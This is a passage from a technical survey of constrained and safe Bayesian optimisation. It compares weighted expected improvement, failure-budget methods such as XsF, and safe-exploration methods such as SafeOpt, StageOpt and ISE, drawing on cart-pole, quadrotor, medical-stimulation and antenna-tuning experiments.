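Independence between cost and failure is often a poor assumption for controllers, because an aggressive setting tends to have a lower cost and a higher risk of failure. Suppose the model predicts a cost equal to η with a standard deviation of 1, and a success probability of 0.5. The weighted score, which is the expected improvement multiplied by the success probability, is 0.20. But if the setting fails exactly when its cost would have been below η, the true expected improvement is zero. The weighted score therefore overestimates the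 improvement near a border where the cost keeps falling until the machine fails.

Schonlau, Welch and Jones introduced the rule in *Global Versus Local Search in Constrained Optimization of Computer Models* (1998). According to Gramacy and Lee, they dealt with deterministic simulations whose constraint outputs had to stay between known limits, and they assumed independence because it gave a formula instead of a slow simulation. Snoek's 2013 thesis applied the weighting to simulations that crash or never finish. The rule is still in use, and *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder* (2025) describes Gardner and colleagues' version as a popular choice for single-objective problems.

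*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, by Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, uses the same product but sets the benchmark η to the lowest predicted objective value among settings whose success probability is at least 1 − δ. One of its experiments uses δ = 0.05. This probability threshold determines which settings can be the final answer, but the next trial can still have a low probability of success.

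In two tests with five runs per method, the weighted rule did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation that gave every violation a fixed bad value. One test tuned five parameters of a program that sorts documents by topic, and the other tuned a neural network whose training sometimes diverged. The researchers attribute the difference to the sharp jumps that the fixed bad values create in the cost model.

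Gramacy and Lee start from the fact that a trial can break a constraint and still return a cost. That cost may reveal more about the best setting than a successful trial would. Their score for a trial at x is

∫ p(x′) [EI(x′) − EI(x′ | x)] dx′,

where EI(x′ | x) is the expected improvement that would remain at another setting x′ after a trial at x. The model can calculate this before anyone runs the trial. A trial scores highly if it would settle a lot about settings that are likely to work, even if it fails itself. This is useful when c is a limit on overshoot and every run returns a cost. After a crash there is no cost to learn from, so most of the reason for a deliberate trial in the failure region disappears.

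### Before the first success

Expected improvement is measured against a successful result, so the weighted rule cannot be calculated until a trial has succeeded. Until then, the usual solution is to ignore the objective and run the trial with the highest p(x), as Gelbart and colleagues and Marco and colleagues both do. Each failure lowers p(x) around the setting that failed, and the search moves to wherever p(x) is now highest. If the only trial so far is a crash at a gain of −2.5, and the prior mean is the same everywhere, the next trial is at −10, as far away as the range allows.

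*A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) objects that ignoring the objective until a trial succeeds wastes the objective values already measured. This objection applies when failed trials still return a value. Under crash constraints they return none, so ignoring the objective before the first success loses no information.

Measured constraint values help much more at this stage than crash labels do. Gardner and colleagues tested a problem whose working regions were so small that none of 30 uniformly random trials succeeded. Their search found those regions within 30 trials because each failure returned a value of g, and these values showed the direction in which g was falling, which crash labels can't do. The five-parameter search on the robot Apollo had 51 failures before its first success, and a fragile machine would not have survived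 them. An engineer who can tolerate only a few failures should therefore find one working setting by other means first.

With the benchmark used by Gelbart and colleagues, the search can keep ignoring the objective even after a trial has succeeded. In the cart-pole example, three gains had worked, but the classifier gave none of them the 0.95 probability of success required when δ = 0.05, so the search would still ignore the objective. Gardner and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best successful trial as the benchmark.

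### Searching along the border

The best setting is often next to settings that fail, and the weighted rule may be slow to try it. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) warns that the combined success probability is close to zero at the edge of the constraints. This overstates the problem for a single constraint, since p is about 0.5 where the model predicts the border. But the probabilities of independent constraints multiply, so where four of them all reach their limits, p is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The rule is therefore slowest to try the optimum when it lies in a corner between several constraints. *Bayesian Optimisation for Constrained Problems* (2021) mentions a 2017 variant that combines the two factors differently to make solutions on the border easier to find.

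Lindberg and Lee replace p, the probability of success, with an entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. They skew it to peak where p is above one half. A setting that is almost certain to work then scores close to zero, however good its predicted objective value. This keeps the trials near the border between success and failure, but by design it favours risky settings throughout the search, so it suits simulations better than fragile machines.

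*Combined Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation Skills* (Englert and Toussaint, 2016) introduced a more careful method, PIBU ("probability of improvement with boundary uncertainty"), for robots that learn from success and failure labels. Where the classifier predicts success, PIBU scores a candidate trial by its probability of beating the best cost so far. On the predicted border, where success and failure are equally likely, the score is the classifier's uncertainty about its hidden function. Giving that function a negative prior mean keeps the predicted success region closed around the known successes. The search lowers the cost inside this region and pushes the border outwards where the classifier is most uncertain.

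Marco and colleagues included PIBU in the tests of their crash-constraint model. The table shows the share of each search's 100 trials that succeeded, averaged over 100 searches that all started from a working setting.

| Test function | PIBU | Weighted expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters | 96% | 75% |
| 6 parameters | 81% | 48% |
| 10 parameters | 86% | 93% |

The weighted rule had an advantage in this comparison because it knew the threshold and received the true constraint value after every failure, while PIBU had only labels. PIBU still failed much less often with two and six parameters, but it ended with worse results in both cases because it explored around its starting point and missed better working regions elsewhere.

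Other entropy methods measure uncertainty about where the best feasible setting lies, instead of uncertainty about the outcome of one trial. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* scores a trial by how much it should reduce that uncertainty. The search therefore tries settings near the border of the feasible region only when the border's exact position affects which setting is best. Because the score doesn't require a best result so far to compare against, it also works before any trial has succeeded.

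Gelbart and colleagues instead use entropy to decide whether to measure the cost or the constraint. In their neural-network test, the constraint was a limit of one million weights, which a program can count without training the network. Checking the constraint alone can't produce an improvement, and neither can measuring the cost alone at a setting that may be infeasible, so expected improvement can't be used to choose between them. Their method first picks a setting with the weighted rule, then makes the measurement that yields the most information per unit of resources used. On a two-parameter test function, it measured the cost 33 times and the constraint 17 times. An engineer who can check part of a constraint without running the machine, for instance by calculating the motor load, can avoid some failures in the same way.

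### Why weighting does not limit the number of failures

Bachoc and colleagues proved that, in their sign-based model, the best successful result of a weighted search approaches the optimum with probability one as the number of trials grows without limit. The proof assumes that the Gaussian processes describe the objective and the hidden function correctly. It also requires a kernel under which distant trials never completely determine the value at a point, which is true of Matérn kernels but not of the squared exponential.

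The convergence depends on failures. At any setting some distance from all previous trials, p and EI both stay above zero, so their product does too. As the scores elsewhere shrink, the search eventually runs a trial there. Its trials come arbitrarily close to every setting, including those deep inside a failure region, so the number of failures has no upper limit.

Searches of realistic length can also include many failed trials, because the product assigns zero both to a failure, however severe, and to a successful trial that improves nothing. Gardner and colleagues show how much this can matter in a test on approximate search for similar items in a database. Two parameters controlled the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and a trial failed if its classification error was higher than that of an exact search. They ran the optimisation ten times on each of eight data sets, with 100 trials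 per run.

On average, the weighted rule found a faster setting than random sampling on all eight data sets. But between 54% and 97% of its trials failed, and on six of the data sets it failed more often than random sampling did. On a collection of face images, 89% of its trials failed, compared with 70% for random sampling. Gardner and colleagues explain that the search time was often still falling at the border, so the weighted rule kept testing settings there, many of them slightly too inaccurate. This was sensible because an inaccurate trial did no damage, but such a high failure rate would be a more serious problem for a cart-pole, which a fall could damage.

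An engineer who can express the harm of a failure in the units of the objective could subtract a penalty from the score, for example κ(1 − p), where κ is the penalty for one failure. In the variant of the first example where A has an expected improvement of 0.50, the weighted scores are 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B, so A would be chosen. With κ = 0.05, the scores become 0.060 and 0.085, and B would be chosen instead. The penalty makes failures rarer but still doesn't limit their number.

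### Adapting the risk to the failures left

In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) designed a search with an explicit failure budget. They point out that earlier constrained methods do not account for how many failures remain when choosing each trial. Methods that allow no failures, by contrast, leave the budget unused.

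The new search, called XsF, adjusts a required success probability ρ after every trial. A higher ρ means more caution. One sentence in the paper says the reverse, linking a large ρ to a greater tolerance of failures, but the equations leave no doubt. The value of ρ selects one of two modes:

- In the cautious mode, when ρ is above 0.5, the search runs the trial with the highest acquisition score among settings with p(x) ≥ ρ.
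- In the risky mode, when ρ is 0.5 or lower, it multiplies the acquisition score by p(x) and applies no minimum. This lets it jump to regions far from the known successes, while the factor p(x) steers it away from known failures.

Until it has found a working region, the search always uses the risky mode. It therefore doesn't need a safe start.

Marco and colleagues score candidate trials with a new acquisition function, excursion search, instead of expected improvement. It draws plausible values u for the lowest achievable cost. For each u, it multiplies how likely the cost at a candidate x is to equal u by how steep the cost function is expected to be there. The score is high where the cost function probably passes through its estimated minimum level. Early in a search, the values of u lie far below the measured costs, which favours unexplored regions. Later they move close to the best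 result and keep the search near it.

The rule for changing ρ borrows from control engineering. It converts ρ to a point on the normal scale, z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), which can take any value, and updates it by

z_new = z + (z_safe − z) F / b + (z_risk − z) b / (2n).

Here F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 if it succeeded, b is the number of failures still allowed, and n is the number of trials left. The targets z_safe = 2.33 and z_risk = −2.33 correspond to ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01. A failure moves z towards the safe target, and moves it further when b is small. The last term moves z slowly back towards the risky target, and does so faster when b is large relative to n.

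Marco and colleagues start with ρ = 0.1, which is z = −1.28. Suppose that a trial fails while ρ still has this value, and that 50 trials are left. If five failures remain, the update is

z_new = −1.28 + (2.33 + 1.28)/5 + (−2.33 + 1.28) × 5/100 ≈ −0.61,

and Φ(−0.61) gives ρ ≈ 0.27. The result depends strongly on the remaining budget.

| Failures left | New ρ | Mode of the next trial |
|---|---|---|
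| 5 | 0.27 | risky |
| 3 | 0.46 | risky |
| 2 | 0.69 | cautious |
| 1 | 0.99 | cautious |

A success in the same position, with five failures left, would have lowered ρ only from 0.10 to 0.09. After a late failure that leaves one failure in the budget and ρ at 0.99, the search needs 37 successes in a row before it returns to the risky mode, with 13 trials to go. When the failure budget is used up, ρ stays at 0.99 for the rest of the search, and when more failures than trials remain, ρ drops to 0.01.

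The failure budget is a hard limit in the problem statement, but the method can't guarantee staying within it. In the risky mode, ρ doesn't limit the next trial, so a trial with p = 0.1 can go ahead when ρ is 0.27. After the last permitted failure, each trial may still have a 1% chance of failing. Over 40 such trials, the chance of going over budget is up to 33%, even if the model's probabilities are correct. If a failure beyond the budget would destroy the machine, the engineer should enter a smaller budget than the real one and stop the search when the smaller budget is used up.

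### Tests of the failure budget

Marco and colleagues compared XsF with weighted expected improvement and predictive entropy search on two standard test functions. The constraint divided the range of settings into 64 blocks for six parameters and 1,024 for ten, with separate failure regions scattered among them. They ran each method 50 times, with 100 trials and a budget of ten failures per run. The two competing methods stopped when they had used up the failure budget.

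| Method | Regret, 6 parameters | Successes, 6 parameters | Regret, 10 parameters | Successes, 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XsF | 0.09 | 90% | 0.70 | 28% |
| Weighted expected improvement | 0.33 | 68% | 0.75 | 15% |
| Predictive entropy search | 0.14 | 61% | 0.74 | 16% |

The percentages are successes out of the 100 trials allowed, not out of the trials that took place. A search that runs all 100 trials within its failure budget has at least 90 successes, so an average below 90% means that some runs ended early. With ten parameters, weighted expected improvement averaged 15 successes. If it also had ten failures, it stopped after about 25 trials.

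The same reasoning puts XsF at about 38 trials in ten dimensions. Marco and colleagues don't explain what ended its runs, and they describe the search as continuing cautiously after the last permitted failure. If it had continued to trial 100, a success rate of 28% would mean 72 failures on a budget of ten. Early stopping is more plausible, because they report that XsF completed more trials than its competitors there, which would not be worth noting if every run completed all its trials. Either way, ten failures were too few for a problem with ten parameters, and every method ended far from the optimum.

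The six-parameter results are better evidence for the method. XsF clearly beat weighted expected improvement. Its lead of 0.05 over predictive entropy search is less certain, because results varied widely between runs and the lead is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the budget rule, because XsF also has a different acquisition function. Without constraints, excursion search reached a regret of 0.02 on the six-parameter function, compared with 0.75 for expected improvement and 0.34 for the best of the four other methods. XsF may therefore have won the constrained test partly because excursion search is a better optimiser on this function. A fairer test would give weighted expected improvement the same rule for ρ, or at least let it continue with a high minimum probability after its tenth failure.

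In a further test, Marco and colleagues drew three-parameter functions from the model itself and fixed the kernel parameters at their true values, which removed one source of error. With 100 trials and 15 permitted failures, XsF had an average regret of 0.30, compared with 0.71 for weighted expected improvement and 1.32 for predictive entropy search. XsF's success rate was 52%, so many runs ended early even with a correct model. They measured regret from an assumed lower bound because they didn't know each function's true minimum.

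They also tested XsF on two practical problems. In one, they compressed a small image-recognition network to less than 15 kB by tuning three parameters. They allowed 20 trials of about 25 minutes each, of which five could fail. XsF had the lowest regret over five repeats, and its best network took up 12.4 kB with an error of 0.76%. In the other, they tuned four gains for a simulated cart-pole, and a trial failed if the cart ran past the end of its rail. With 15 failures allowed in 100 trials, XsF found a better controller than the other two methods over ten repeats.

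In all these tests, failed trials still returned a constraint value, so the tests did not cover crashes. The rule for ρ needs only a success probability and a count of failures, so it should also work with a classifier or GPCR. But a crash gives those models less information than a constraint value would, and their early probabilities may be too low for the cautious mode. For example, if a classifier gives every setting a success probability below 0.8, no setting is allowed when ρ is 0.99.

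### Limiting the total size of violations

A failure budget counts a tilt of 21° and a tilt of 60° as one failure each. That makes sense when any failure stops the trial, but some limits can be exceeded slightly with little harm. For example, a motor wears a little faster if it runs slightly too hot for a minute, but burns out if it runs far too hot.

Xu, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *VABO*, set a budget for the total size of constraint violations during the search. They developed the method to reduce the energy use of vapour-compression systems, the machinery inside air conditioners and refrigerators. It chooses trials by weighted expected improvement, but considers only settings whose violation will fit within the available budget with high probability.

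If V is the excess that the next trial may use, and the constraint model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the probability of staying within it is

P(g(x) ≤ c + V) = Φ((c + V − μ(x)) / σ(x)).

Suppose the tilt limit is 20°, V is 3° and this probability must be at least 0.95. The made-up predictions below show how the rule can reverse the order of two settings.

| Predicted tilt | Chance of staying below 20° | Chance of staying below 23° | Decision |
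|---|---|---|---|
| 19° ± 2° | 0.69 | 0.98 | admitted |
| 15° ± 5° | 0.84 | 0.95 (just under) | rejected |

The setting with a mean of 19° is more likely to exceed the limit, but probably only slightly. The other setting will probably stay within the limit, but its prediction is uncertain enough that it could produce a very large tilt.

This approach needs a measurement of how far each failed trial exceeded the limit. On the cart-pole, the engineer would have to move the emergency stop past 20°, to an angle from which the controller can still recover the pole. The approach can't be used for crashes, because a robot that has shut down can't provide that measurement.

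### Comparisons on laboratory problems

Failed syntheses and unstable materials are common in chemistry, and automated laboratories need a rule for avoiding them. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining a Gaussian-process classifier with an acquisition function. The tests used artificial functions and two design problems based on earlier studies. In one, candidate perovskites (a family of crystals used in solar cells) could be unstable, and in the other, candidate cancer drugs could be too hard to synthesise. Rules that took moderate risks generally produced more valid experiments than methods without a feasibility model, and found the best candidates at least as quickly. Where only a small part of the range failed, the simpler methods were competitive.

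That last result may help explain why the classifier brought no benefit over floor padding in the materials-growth tests described earlier. It also suggests checking how many of the initial trials fail. If few do, the choice between feasibility rules probably matters little. However, the perovskite and drug tests replayed existing data, so they leave out some of the consequences of a real failure.

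Stricker and colleagues leave the trade-off to a person instead of a formula. Their software plots the predicted yield, the model's uncertainty and the probability of meeting the quality limits on separate axes, and shows only candidates that no other candidate beats on every axis. An expert can set a minimum for any of these values and change it during the search. In the example at the start of this section, the display would include both A and B, and the expert would decide whether A's larger improvement is worth an 80% risk.

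Stricker and colleagues tested this on a simulated culture of hamster cells, which drug makers use to produce antibodies, with eight parameters. The method did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the simulated expert had perfect knowledge of the process, but a real expert would know less. They say that beating the automatic method was not their aim. The display is probably most useful when failures differ in ways the model doesn't represent, for example when the expert knows that one kind of failed culture wastes an afternoon and another wastes two weeks.

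## Exploring when no failure can be tolerated

A search that is allowed a limited number of failures finds the machine's limits by occasionally crossing them. If the first failure could wreck the machine or injure someone, the search has to identify unsafe settings before trying them, which it can't do from success labels.

Suppose two cart-poles have a tilt limit of 20°. On the first, gains of −9, −6 and −4 produce maximum tilts of 4°, 9° and 14°. The second gives the same results except at −4, where the tilt reaches 19.9°. All three trials succeed on both machines, so any rule that uses only success or failure labels has to pick the same next gain for both. A step beyond −4 may be harmless on the first machine but will probably drop the pole on the second. To rule out such a failure using labels alone, the search could never try a new gain.

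Knowing how fast the tilt can change doesn't help to identify new safe gains if each run records only success or failure. If the tilt changes by at most L per unit of gain, and a run at gain x has a measured tilt g(x), then the tilt stays within the limit c for every gain within (c − g(x))/L of x. A success label shows only that g(x) ≤ c, so this distance may be zero. A classifier can still give an untried gain a high success probability, but that probability comes from its prior and kernel, not from a measured distance to the limit.

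Zero-failure methods therefore need a measured margin from every trial and a limit that the engineer already knows. GPCR can estimate an unknown limit, but only by using failures. The search also needs a safe starting point. Before the first trial, the tilt model used earlier has a mean of 12° and a standard deviation of 8° at every gain, so a tilt of 28°, two standard deviations above the mean, is plausible at any of them. The model therefore can't classify any gain as safe, and someone has to supply the first one.

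### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which starts from at least one safe setting and works outward. One of its intended uses was medical treatment, where a doctor can't try a stimulation pattern that might hurt the patient. In the original version, the search minimises the same quantity g that has to stay below the limit c, so one Gaussian process is enough. Each round has five steps:

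1. For every setting, calculate a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep that one.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ c. Here d is the distance between the settings, and L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the fastest rate at which g can change with distance.
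3. Mark a safe setting as a candidate optimum if its lower bound is no higher than the lowest upper bound in the safe set. The other safe settings are almost certainly not the best.
4. Mark a safe setting as a candidate expander if l(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ c for at least one x′ outside the safe set. A favourable result there could enlarge the safe set.
5. Among all the candidates, run a trial at the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

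Suppose c = 0, L = 2 and a safe setting has an upper bound of −0.6 on g. At a distance d from it, g can be at most −0.6 + 2d, so SafeOpt certifies every setting within 0.3. If the lower bound at the same setting is −1, the true value might be low enough to certify everything within 0.5. The safe setting is therefore a candidate expander if a setting 0.4 away is still uncertified.

Many trials end up near the edge of the safe set, where the model is least certain. The safe set never shrinks. It grows in bursts, because several trials may only narrow the bounds before the next setting qualifies. The search can stop when the widest gap among the candidates falls below a chosen tolerance ε. It then returns the safe setting with the lowest upper bound.

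The engineer has to supply L, and the range of gains that SafeOpt certifies depends heavily on it. After a cart-pole run at −9 with a tilt of 4°, the tilt model described above gives an upper bound of 6.1° there for β = 2. SafeOpt then certifies gains up to −5.5 if L is 4° per unit of gain, but only up to −7.6 if L is 10°. The measured tilts rise by 2.5° per unit between −6 and −4, but nobody knows that before the trials, and if L is too low, SafeOpt can certify gains that fail.

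### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove two statements about SafeOpt, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ that the user chooses:

- Every trial in the search satisfies g(x) ≤ c.
- After a finite number of trials, the recommended setting is within ε of the best setting reachable from the start.

The probability covers the whole search, not each trial separately. The proof assumes a finite list of settings, a starting set whose members are all safe, and a function g that changes no faster than L. The noise must average zero whatever happened before, and it must never exceed a fixed size. The squared *RKHS norm* of g, which measures how large and how rough g is relative to the chosen kernel, must be at most B. Finally, β has to follow the formula

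β² = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γₜ is the most information that t trials can provide about the function.

This formula gives very wide bounds. With B = 1, δ = 0.05, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, β is about 98 for the first trial, and no useful setting would qualify as safe. The formula for the number of trials gives more than 300 million if 100 settings are reachable and ε is 0.1. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but an engineer with 30 trials has to rely on a much smaller β and on experiments.

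The word "reachable" limits the second statement. From a safe setting x, the search can reach x′ in one step if

g(x) + ε + L·d(x, x′) ≤ c,

and it can repeat such steps from every setting it reaches. With c = 0, L = 2, g(x) = −0.6 and ε = 0.1, a step can cover 0.25. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that learns g only to within ε can certify anything beyond this region. If a band of failing gains separates the best gain from the starting one, SafeOpt settles for the best gain on its own side. GoSafe, a later method, can cross such a band by switching to a backup controller during the trial.

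### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) removes L because it is one more parameter to tune in practice. In this version, a setting belongs to the safe set if its own upper bound satisfies u(x) ≤ c. To test whether a safe setting is an expander, the software adds an imaginary exact measurement equal to l(x), recalculates the bounds, and checks whether any new setting would join the safe set. This takes a lot of computing, so the software starts with the most uncertain settings and stops at the first expander it finds.

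The table applies this rule to the cart-pole, with the same tilt model, a limit of 20° and β = 2. Each new trial is at the edge of the region that the model has just certified.

| Latest trial | Largest tilt | Gains certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | none |
| −9 | 4° | −10 to −6.0 |
| −6 | 9° | −10 to −4.1 |
| −4.1 | 14° | −10 to −2.9 |

Three trials certify most of the range without a failure, and the steps get shorter as the tilt approaches the limit. The next trial would be at −2.9. If it produced a tilt of 17° or less, the model would wrongly certify −2.5, where the pole falls, because the tilt of a falling pole jumps instead of rising smoothly. A safe search needs a margin that shrinks gradually before failure, so the engineer should look for one before relying on these bounds.

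Dropping L moves the assumption about how fast g can change into the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise choosing the kernel's parameters conservatively, with a short lengthscale and large variances for the function and the noise. The search then takes smaller steps and needs more trials.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. They tuned two gains, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and to its speed. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre along one axis. There were 10,000 possible combinations, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash.

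The safety limit applied to the cost, which can serve as a proxy for stability because unstable controllers usually have a much higher cost if the trial lasts long enough. The limit has to be somewhat worse than the starting controller's cost, because otherwise the search can't certify any neighbouring setting as safe. Read literally, the printed formula sets the limit 5% better than the starting cost, which would classify the starting controller as unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues presumably meant 5% worse.

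The search started with both gains at −0.4, which kept the drone stable but performed poorly. None of the 30 trials broke the limit. The first three stayed close to the start, later ones spread across the safe region, and the search then sampled more finely around the best gains. The final controller made the drone respond quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and that controller is unstable.

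The experiment shows that the method can tune real hardware in a practical number of trials, but it can't establish a low failure rate. Even if the trials were independent and equally risky, 30 successes in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%. The cautious model settings probably helped prevent failures. The lengthscale was 0.05 in a range 0.7 wide, so a single trial gave the model little information about distant gains.

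Checking a grid becomes impractical as parameters are added. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and five give ten billion. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, replace the full check with a series of smaller optimisation problems, solved by pattern search, and keep the same definitions of the safe set and the candidates. In a two-parameter test, the best settings lay on the border of a hole in the feasible region. The search reached that border, and every trial on the way was feasible.

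### Mapping the safe region first

SafeOpt tests the most uncertain candidate. When the cost and the constraint are different quantities, this means comparing the uncertainty about a gripping force, for example, with the uncertainty about a temperature, so the choice of candidate depends on the units used. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this comparison with StageOpt, a method that splits the search into two stages. StageOpt first tests only candidate expanders until the safe set stops growing, then runs an ordinary optimiser inside the safe set.

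StageOpt's guarantee resembles SafeOpt's and also covers only the reachable region. It uses a newer formula for the width of the bounds,

β = B + τ √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where τ is the size of the noise. In the example where SafeOpt's formula gave 98 for the first trial, this one gives 1.9. A β of 2, which many experiments use, is therefore not far from what theory requires when B is 1. For a real machine, however, B is unknown.

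In simulations, StageOpt and SafeOpt each ran 100 trials from ten safe starting points on each of 30 sets of random functions. The constraints varied only a tenth as much as the objective, a mismatch StageOpt was designed for. StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found good settings sooner. In a simpler test with one constraint, the two performed about equally well, and expected improvement with a probability constraint did worse. To match the overall guarantee, Sui and colleagues allowed it a failure probability of only 0.001 per trial, which made it so conservative that it never found the optimum.

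StageOpt then chose stimulation patterns for a patient with a spinal cord injury who was practising gripping. An implant with 32 electrodes delivered the patterns, and the patient's preferences between them replaced a measured objective. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had found.

No failures in 564 trials is stronger evidence than none in 30, although all 564 involved one patient, and later trials may have repeated patterns that had already proved safe. The first stage can also be long. In this experiment, the physicians judged that the search had found the whole safe region only after 300 to 400 trials, far more than most hardware experiments can run.

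Much of that effort may go into settings that could never be the best. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta et al.) criticises earlier methods for trying to learn whether every setting is safe. Its add-on lets an ordinary optimiser propose a setting, then explores the safe set only as far as needed to learn whether that setting is safe. On the cart-pole, if low costs are likely only around −5, the search wouldn't use trials to find out how close to −2 it can go.

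### Choosing trials for what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt and StageOpt test the setting about which the model is most uncertain, but that isn't always the setting that reveals most about safety. If the predicted tilt is 5° ± 3°, another trial would reduce the uncertainty but hardly change the verdict under a 20° limit. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, base the choice on the verdict itself. They measure how uncertain it is at a setting z by an entropy, which they approximate as

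H(z) ≈ ln 2 × exp(−m² / (π ln 2)), with m = (c − μ(z)) / σ(z).

The entropy is 0.69 when the predicted value lies exactly on the limit. It falls to 0.11, close to the exact entropy, when the prediction is two standard deviations below the limit. The method, ISE, calculates how much a trial at a safe setting x would reduce H(z) on average, and chooses the x and z with the largest reduction. z can be any setting, safe or not, because no trial takes place there.

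ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant L nor a grid. Bottero and colleagues tested it on 100 random functions of two parameters, with 100 trials each. ISE certified at least as much of the range as StageOpt with the best of several values of L, and about as much as the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues. In a further test, StageOpt ran out of candidate expanders near the limit when L was too high. When L was too low, it counted almost every setting as an expander and wasted trials far from the border.

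In tests with nine and ten parameters, ISE found better settings than the StageOpt-like methods with the same number of trials. The noise in these tests was stronger in one half of the range than in the other, and only ISE accounts for this when choosing a trial. All the methods searched along randomly chosen lines instead of the whole range at once to keep the computation manageable.

ISE's theoretical result about exploration is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually disappears, but not that ISE will find the entire reachable region.

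Bottero and colleagues also counted violations. On the random functions, which came from the same Gaussian process that the methods used as their model, 0.01% to 0.05% of trials broke the constraint. When they tuned three gains for a simulated cart-pole with a tilt limit of 0.28 radians (about 16°), 5.0% of StageOpt's trials and 5.5% of ISE's broke the limit. The two methods have similar rates because they define the safe set in the same way and differ only in which of its members they test.

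All of these tests used β = 2. If the model were correct, a setting at the edge of the safe set would fail with a probability of 2.3%, and settings further inside would fail less often. The average failure rate of 5% therefore suggests that the Gaussian process didn't describe the cart-pole well enough. ISE found the safe region efficiently, but this failure rate is far too high for a machine that a single failure would destroy.

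### Safe measurement with a classifier

In the same year as SafeOpt, Schreiter and colleagues studied how to build an accurate model of an engine or a gas turbine, rather than find its best setting, from a limited number of measurements while avoiding operating points that could damage it. This task is called safe *active learning*. It resembles StageOpt's first stage but differs mainly in that the measurements should make the whole model accurate as well as locate the border of the safe region.

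Their method uses two Gaussian processes. One models the quantity of interest, and an entropy criterion picks the measurement that should reveal most about it. The other is a classifier that separates safe from unsafe regions and restricts the choice to those it predicts are safe. Because this classifier also uses measured values near the border, it can avoid the difficulty with the two cart-poles. They tested the method by exploring controllers that hold a pendulum upright.

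Schreiter and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. The simplest bound of this kind adds up the risks of the individual trials:

P(at least one failure in n trials) ≤ n × (1 − Φ(β)),

if the model is correct and every trial's predicted value lies at least β standard deviations inside the limit. It holds even if the failures depend on each other. With β = 2 and 30 trials, it gives 0.68, which is hardly a guarantee. To bring it down to 0.05, each trial may have a risk of at most 0.17%, which requires a β of about 2.9.

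Bottero and colleagues state that setting β = 2 limits the risk of failure in each trial separately, not over the whole search. An engineer who wants to limit the total risk can set β from the planned number of trials, but the certified region then grows more slowly.

An engine test bench moves continuously from one operating point to the next, so every point on the way must also be safe. *Efficiently computable safety bounds for Gaussian processes* provides provable bounds for such problems, using the modelled function's most extreme value instead of checking points one at a time. The method needs far fewer random samples to estimate high safety probabilities, and its tests included a real engine.

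### Borrowing data from similar machines

A cautious search spends its first trials close to the starting point. If each trial takes a day, as it can on a mobile phone network, that delay matters. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, shorten it by borrowing data from other antennas. They tune either the width of an antenna's beam or the angle at which it points downwards. The constraint requires that enough users receive an adequate signal. To tune the angle, their method, CoSBO, works as follows:

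1. Use results from tuning the beam width, which the new antenna and the others already have, to find the antenna whose performance curve correlates best with the new one's.
2. Take ten data points about the angle from that antenna and add them to the new antenna's models. The models treat borrowed points as less certain than the antenna's own measurements.
3. Continue with a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

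Castell Blasco and Bouton tested CoSBO on 15 simulated networks, with ten starting points each and 60 trials per search. When they tuned the angle, CoSBO reached the optimum about seven trials earlier than the same search without borrowed data, which could save a week on a real network. When they tuned the beam width, CoSBO was slightly ahead in the early trials, but the two methods' results largely overlapped. When they borrowed from the least similar antenna instead, CoSBO did about as well as the search without borrowed data.

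The CoSBO paper describes the method as safe but reports no count of violations, although one could have been obtained from the simulated coverage values. The count would be useful because borrowed data can weaken the safety certificate. Two curves can be perfectly correlated even if one is always lower. If one antenna covers 20% fewer users than another at every angle, their coverage curves still have a correlation of 1, and data borrowed from the better antenna would overstate the other's safety margin. CoSBO also computes the correlation from the performance curves, not from the coverage that the constraint limits.

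In one of their examples, the borrowed data produced three separate safe regions, and the search explored all of them. This can help the search past the reachability limit, since it no longer has to cross an unsafe band step by step. But the first trial in a new region depends on measurements from a different antenna. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation in future work. If a failure would be serious, the engineer should also compare the measured margins of the two machines at a few settings that are safe on both, and widen the bounds on the borrowed data by at least the largest difference.

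## Checking whether a safety guarantee holds in practice

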